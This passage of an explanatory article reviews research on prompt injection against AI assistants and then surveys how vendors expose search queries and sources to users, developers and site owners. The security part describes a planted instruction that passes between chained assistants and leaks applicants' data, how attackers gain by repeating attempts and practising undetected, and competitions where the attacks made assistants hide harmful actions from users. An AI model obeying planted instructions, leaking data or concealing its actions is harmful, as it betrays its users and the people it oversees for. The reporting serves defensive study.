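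The protection can also fail when several assistants work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three assistants, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction, another summarised the result, and a third sent the summary to a colleague. The summarising assistant handled the instruction safely as untrusted data, but then pasted the summary into its request to the third assistant. That assistant's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user, and sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

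Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired this by passing instructions and data between assistants separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each assistant and 0.0% with the repair. The repair reduced the number of completed tasks, but the reduction was smaller with more capable models and modest with the strongest. That is a hopeful sign for CaMeL's effect on task completion in general. However, they ran these tests without permission rules, which seem to account for much of the reduction in the other studies. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, had also worked on CaMeL.

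### One per cent, a hundred times

Most vendors rely on defences that reduce the success rate without guaranteeing zero. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Anthropic reported a 1% success rate for adaptive attacks on its browser assistant. That sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

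P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. This is why Willison says that 99% is a failing grade in security. A product that answers 99% of ordinary questions well is useful, but an attacker can keep looking for the inputs that make it fail.

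But real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt in half of all situations and no chance in the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker succeeds in only 43% of situations, not 63%.

Published results show that repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger, although 63% is still high.

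Some newer models do much better. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports results from another Gray Swan test for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, was 20.8%, so newer models aren't always much safer. Anthropic published the comparison, but Gray Swan designed the test.

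Attempts also cost money, but perhaps too little to discourage attackers. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. Against Gemini 2.5, TAP still needed only 2,160 queries to find a text that worked 94.6% of the time with the calendar tool. A more resistant model would presumably require more queries.

Detection may be a bigger obstacle. David C advises companies to log failed tool calls, because an attacker still refining an attack will probably cause some. This works best if the attacker practises on the victim. A careful attacker could open an account with the same assistant, practise on fake emails, and send the victim only the finished version. The victim's company would then see one attempt, and only the vendor could notice the others.

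So the average success rate across all attempts can be a poor guide to how dangerous the best attempt is. A public competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the UK and US governments' AI institutes shows the difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action, and in nearly all the scenarios the assistant's reply also had to hide that action from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

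Those percentages are far lower than Google's, mainly because they include every failed experiment by every participant, whereas Shi and colleagues selected the best text after thousands of queries and reported how often that text worked. Even so, participants found 8,648 successful attacks, and every model failed at least some of the time. The number of successes grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants weren't running out of ideas when the competition ended. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models.

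The competition made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice, because participants could see the conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, in which neither side gets a second turn. The results don't measure how often real attacks succeed against real assistants.

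Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios because models can learn to resist old ones. Gray Swan had run it six times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a model from the AI company Reflection. The report also describes a three-week contest, with large prizes, against the working software that companies build around their models. This contest should give a better idea of the risk to users than tests of a model alone.

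An attacker who doesn't care which victims they reach has less need to practise the attack. If thousands of people's assistants retrieve the same text, such as a poisoned web page, even a 1% success rate produces tens of victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. The vendor can still limit the damage by recognising the text after the first few cases and blocking it everywhere.

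### What vendors say about a complete solution

Vendors generally don't claim to have solved the problem. Shi and colleagues write that "no single solution, including adversarial training, offers complete immunity". Google combines trained models with other protections, and Shi and colleagues suggest adding designs such as CaMeL. CaMeL's designers write that prompt injection is still not solved. PYMNTS describes Anthropic's 1% as a meaningful risk. It also lists several layers in Microsoft's approach, including Spotlighting and a classifier called Prompt Shields.

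The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. Its headline is based on a newer result in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That improves on 1%, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish a rate of zero. Even if they were a random sample of what a browser assistant encounters, a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would produce no failures about one time in twenty. Some attacks also still work on the same model, since Anthropic reports a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's broader test.

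## Official access to search queries and sources

Planted text can still fool an assistant, so people who rely on its answers have good reason to check what it searched for and which pages it read. Vendors deliberately disclose some of this, but how much a person sees depends on whether they use the app, build software on the model or own a website that the model cites.

Vendors give developers the most access to search queries and sources. Someone who only wants to know what queries a model tends to write can read them in a documented API response instead of relying on undocumented fields in ChatGPT's browser data.

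### What developers receive

Anthropic publishes a sample response in which Claude looks up when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| `query` | "claude shannon birth date" | The search Claude ran |
| `url` and `title` | Wikipedia's page on Shannon | A page the search returned |
| `page_age` | April 30, 2025 | When the site was last updated |
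| `encrypted_content` | A long string of letters and digits | Retrieved text, which the developer can't read |
| `cited_text` | The opening of the Wikipedia page | Up to 150 characters of the cited source |
| `web_search_requests` | 1 | The number of searches |

Claude answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan. The cited passage confirms the date but cuts off mid-word, before mentioning Petoskey. To verify the town, the developer would have to open the Wikipedia page, which may have changed since Claude read it.

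To continue the conversation, the developer sends the encrypted text back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it and return the search results to Claude's context. If the developer alters or omits the encrypted text, the request fails. The encryption keeps the decrypted text out of the developer's records, but Claude can still read and repeat it, as DEJAN AI found. Anthropic doesn't give a reason for the encryption in its documentation.

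A page in the results may never have reached Claude, because Claude's filtering code can discard it first. Anthropic returns an error code if a search fails and an empty list if the search finds nothing, so failed searches are easier to interpret than in ChatGPT's browser data, where an empty list can have several causes.

Google's sample response from the Gemini API, about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, includes the search query and source addresses but no passage from the source pages. The query is "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The next item, `google_search_result`, contains only the code for a box of search suggestions. The answer follows, with an Al Jazeera address attached to the sentence about Spain's win and a UEFA address attached to the sentence about its record fourth title.

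In an older format that Google also documents, the links go through Google's servers and the title is just the website's name, so a developer has to follow the link to find out which page it leads to. Citation positions can also cause mistakes because they are measured in bytes, not characters, according to Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata*. One sentence in Google's example weather forecast has 121 characters but takes up 129 bytes, because it contains eight degree signs of two bytes each. A program that treated the positions as character counts would put the citation eight characters too late.

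Google requires developers to display the search suggestions, which contain Gemini's queries, without changes. Tapping a suggestion must take the user directly to Google's results page. People who use another company's app built on Gemini should therefore be able to see Gemini's searches. However, RESONEO couldn't find the equivalent queries in the data from Google's own AI search.

OpenAI returns a record of each action its search tool takes. The record of a search "usually (but not always)" includes the queries. Developers can also request every URL the model consulted, including data feeds with labels such as `oai-weather`.

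| | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Addresses of cited pages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addresses of other retrieved pages | No | On request | Yes |
| Text of web pages | No | Raw results documented only for images | Encrypted, with short readable passages from cited pages |

This access is inexpensive for a small study. Suppose a consultant tests 200 questions a day for 30 days and each question leads to three searches, for a total of 18,000. Google gives 5,000 free searches a month with its newer models and charges $14 per 1,000 after that, so the searches would cost $182. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000, or $180 in total, and also charges for the retrieved text that Claude reads as input.

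### Why the API and the app can differ

Searches made through OpenAI's API may differ from those ChatGPT users get. Developers using the API choose the model, roughly how much search material it receives and which sites it can use. In ChatGPT, OpenAI makes most of those choices, and the model may also draw on the user's location and past conversations. Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's older interfaces for developers, makes the model search before every answer, whereas in Ahrefs' data, logged-out ChatGPT searched for only about one in seven responses.

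Even the search engine may be different. Amazon offers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, where developers can turn on Amazon's own web search tool. Developers who use that tool are studying OpenAI's model with results from an index that Amazon built and maintains.

API responses are therefore better evidence of how a model writes queries under known settings than of what a particular ChatGPT user saw. General patterns can still be similar in both. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* compares work by people who read browser traffic, saved conversations or API responses, and reports that their findings have started to converge.

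### Terms of use and stability

Companies can avoid the mismatch by testing the consumer apps directly. According to Willison, Promptwatch does this by sending automated prompts to products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. But OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use barred people from automatically extracting data or output. A company that tracks ChatGPT this way may lose its access.

The APIs also come with conditions. Google has its rule about search suggestions, and OpenAI requires apps that display information from web results to show prominent, clickable citations.

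Documented access has changed over time, though usually less abruptly than the fields in ChatGPT's browser data. Anthropic puts a date in the name of each version of its search tool. Its current examples still use the March 2025 version with Claude Opus 5.5, and an older copy of the page has the same response fields as the current one. OpenAI still accepts requests to its earlier preview tool, which lacks some of the newer controls.

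Google has made more changes. Its responses used to include a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly each source supported a sentence. In the weather example, the score was 0.87 for the temperatures and at most about 0.65 for the chance of rain. Google Cloud now tells developers in its reference to ignore this field because it is empty for Gemini 2.5 and later. The newer response format also puts the queries in a different place. Either change could break a program, but its developer could look up the reason.

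### What site owners receive

Website owners need a different kind of access, because the searches that lead to their pages happen in other people's conversations. In February 2026 Microsoft added a report called AI Performance to Bing Webmaster Tools, its free service for site owners. According to Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview*, the report shows how often Copilot, Bing's AI summaries and some partners' products cite a site, and which pages.

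The report also lists "grounding queries", the key phrases the AI used to retrieve the cited content. In March, Microsoft linked these queries to the cited pages. The Bristol shop, for example, could now learn that Copilot had found its dehumidifier page by searching for "quiet dehumidifier bedroom", but not what the customer had typed. The queries are only a sample and cover only searches that ended in a citation, so the owner wouldn't learn from them if Copilot had read the shop's page but cited a competitor. The report also leaves out clicks and where in an answer a citation appeared.

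In June, Microsoft added a way to compare periods and sorted the queries by topic and intent, such as shopping or research. Microsoft's *New AI Visibility Insights in Bing Webmaster Tools* also introduces Citation Share, a site's percentage of all citations shown for one grounding query. Citation Share doesn't show which other sites were cited.

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a similar report that June. The report started with impressions, which count how often links to a site appeared in Google's AI features, broken down by page, country, device and date. Shortly before a UK regulatory deadline of 3 December, Google added clicks, click-through rates and query groups, which combine people's searches into topics. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share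 Data*, Google also gives each group an impression share, which is the percentage of AI responses that included at least one link to the site.

Microsoft's and Google's percentages measure different things. Suppose an assistant gives 500 answers with four citations each, and 150 of them cite the Bristol shop once:

Citation share = 150 / 2,000 = 7.5%

Impression share = 150 / 500 = 30%

Google would display the second figure only as "20–40%". An owner who compared Bing's 7.5% with Google's range might wrongly conclude that the shop was doing much better on Google.

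Outsiders can use the new click data to examine Google's claims about traffic. Google says that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. International Business Times' *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that an independent check of ten sites found an average rate of 2.7% in AI features and 7.1% in regular web search. This doesn't disprove Google's claim, since ten sites are a small sample and an average can hide large differences between sites.

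Regulation may have led Google to release the data sooner. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had ordered Google to give publishers impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI search features. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (2026) describes the rule and quotes Google's Gary Illyes saying, about a month before the deadline, that there was nothing to announce yet. Google released the data worldwide and didn't mention the regulator, so the timing is the main evidence of a connection.

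OpenAI opened its own dashboard, Business Hub, in November 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live* reports that businesses that verify their identity can see mentions, profile views and clicks to their websites. They also get "discovery topics", common themes in the conversations where ChatGPT cites them. An OpenAI spokesperson says in Digiday's *OpenAI’s new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation* that businesses don't see individual prompts or chats. For an online business, a mention counts only if ChatGPT refers to its website, so the total would omit answers that recommend the brand without a link.

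Digiday's *ChatGPT’s new business hub is an early ‘search console moment’ for publishers* reports that the terms for signing up also require businesses to give up certain legal claims against OpenAI, including some about content they published before joining. That matters to publishers who think OpenAI has used their articles without permission. OpenAI told Digiday that the terms "were not intended to cover this scenario", but a publisher's lawyers would probably want the contract to say so. Owners can count visits from ChatGPT without joining, because OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* explains that links from its search results carry the label `utm_source=chatgpt.com`, which ordinary analytics software can read.

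Publishers that license their articles to OpenAI don't appear to get extra search data. WAN-IFRA's *OpenAI's 2026* (2026) reports that Varun Shetty, who runs OpenAI's media partnerships, called proper citation and as many links as possible "core non-negotiables". Citations and links help readers find the articles, but they don't include ChatGPT's search queries.

| Who | Queries | Sources | What they don't get |
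|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Sometimes, while the assistant works | Citations and links | A dependable full record of the search |
| Developer | Yes, with occasional gaps at OpenAI | Cited pages, and often the other retrieved pages | Most of the retrieved text |
| Site owner | A sample from Microsoft, and topics from Google and OpenAI | Citation or impression counts for their own site | Individual prompts and rivals' names |
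| Licensed publisher | No additional access announced | The same counts, with a promise of citations and links from OpenAI | Individual prompts |

### The argument over hidden searches

As this table shows, developers can routinely read a model's queries, but the person who asked the question may not be able to. In *Hidden browsing when using reasoning models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT had begun to show only the first of its searches. The user couldn't tell whether the later searches had happened or ChatGPT had invented its citations, and asked for an optional log of every search, with its settings and the chosen snippets.

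It is unclear from the replies what had changed. One person still saw searches and site visits. Another reported a similar recent problem in Germany and recommended the iPhone or Mac app, but the iPhone app hadn't helped the original user. OpenAI may have been testing different displays on different accounts.

A log would help with some errors. For instance, a user could have seen that ChatGPT looked for Profound's prices on a website the company doesn't run. To check whether an answer followed from the pages, the user would also need the relevant passages. The request for snippets was therefore reasonable, though it is the hardest part for a vendor to grant.

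Privacy is the reason vendors have given most clearly for withholding queries. Google said it "can't expose individual queries while meeting our strict privacy standards" because so many of them are unique. The ChatGPT prompts that reached strangers through Search Console in 2025 show that this risk is real. But Google doesn't always follow this principle, since its ordinary search reports have included AI Mode messages such as "yes, pricing".

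Queries that a model writes can also reveal information about the user. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* describes a user who asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand's new products. OpenAI's advertising system might then search for "shoes appropriate for hiking trip". If the shoe company could read that query, it would learn about a trip that the user had never connected with shoes. OpenAI says advertisers shouldn't expect reports of prompts or inferred intent.

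Privacy is a reason to hide queries from site owners and advertisers, but not from the person whose conversation produced them. Spam, copying and licensing are other possible reasons, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't give them in their documentation. A spammer who knows which words an assistant adds to its searches can write pages to match, and a rival could collect the queries to imitate the assistant's search methods. Both can already get many queries through the APIs, so hiding them in the app mostly inconveniences ordinary users. Licensing is a better reason to withhold article text, and it might explain Anthropic's encryption, but it doesn't apply to the queries.

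OpenAI could give the forum user most of the requested log without the snippets, because its API already produces those records for developers.
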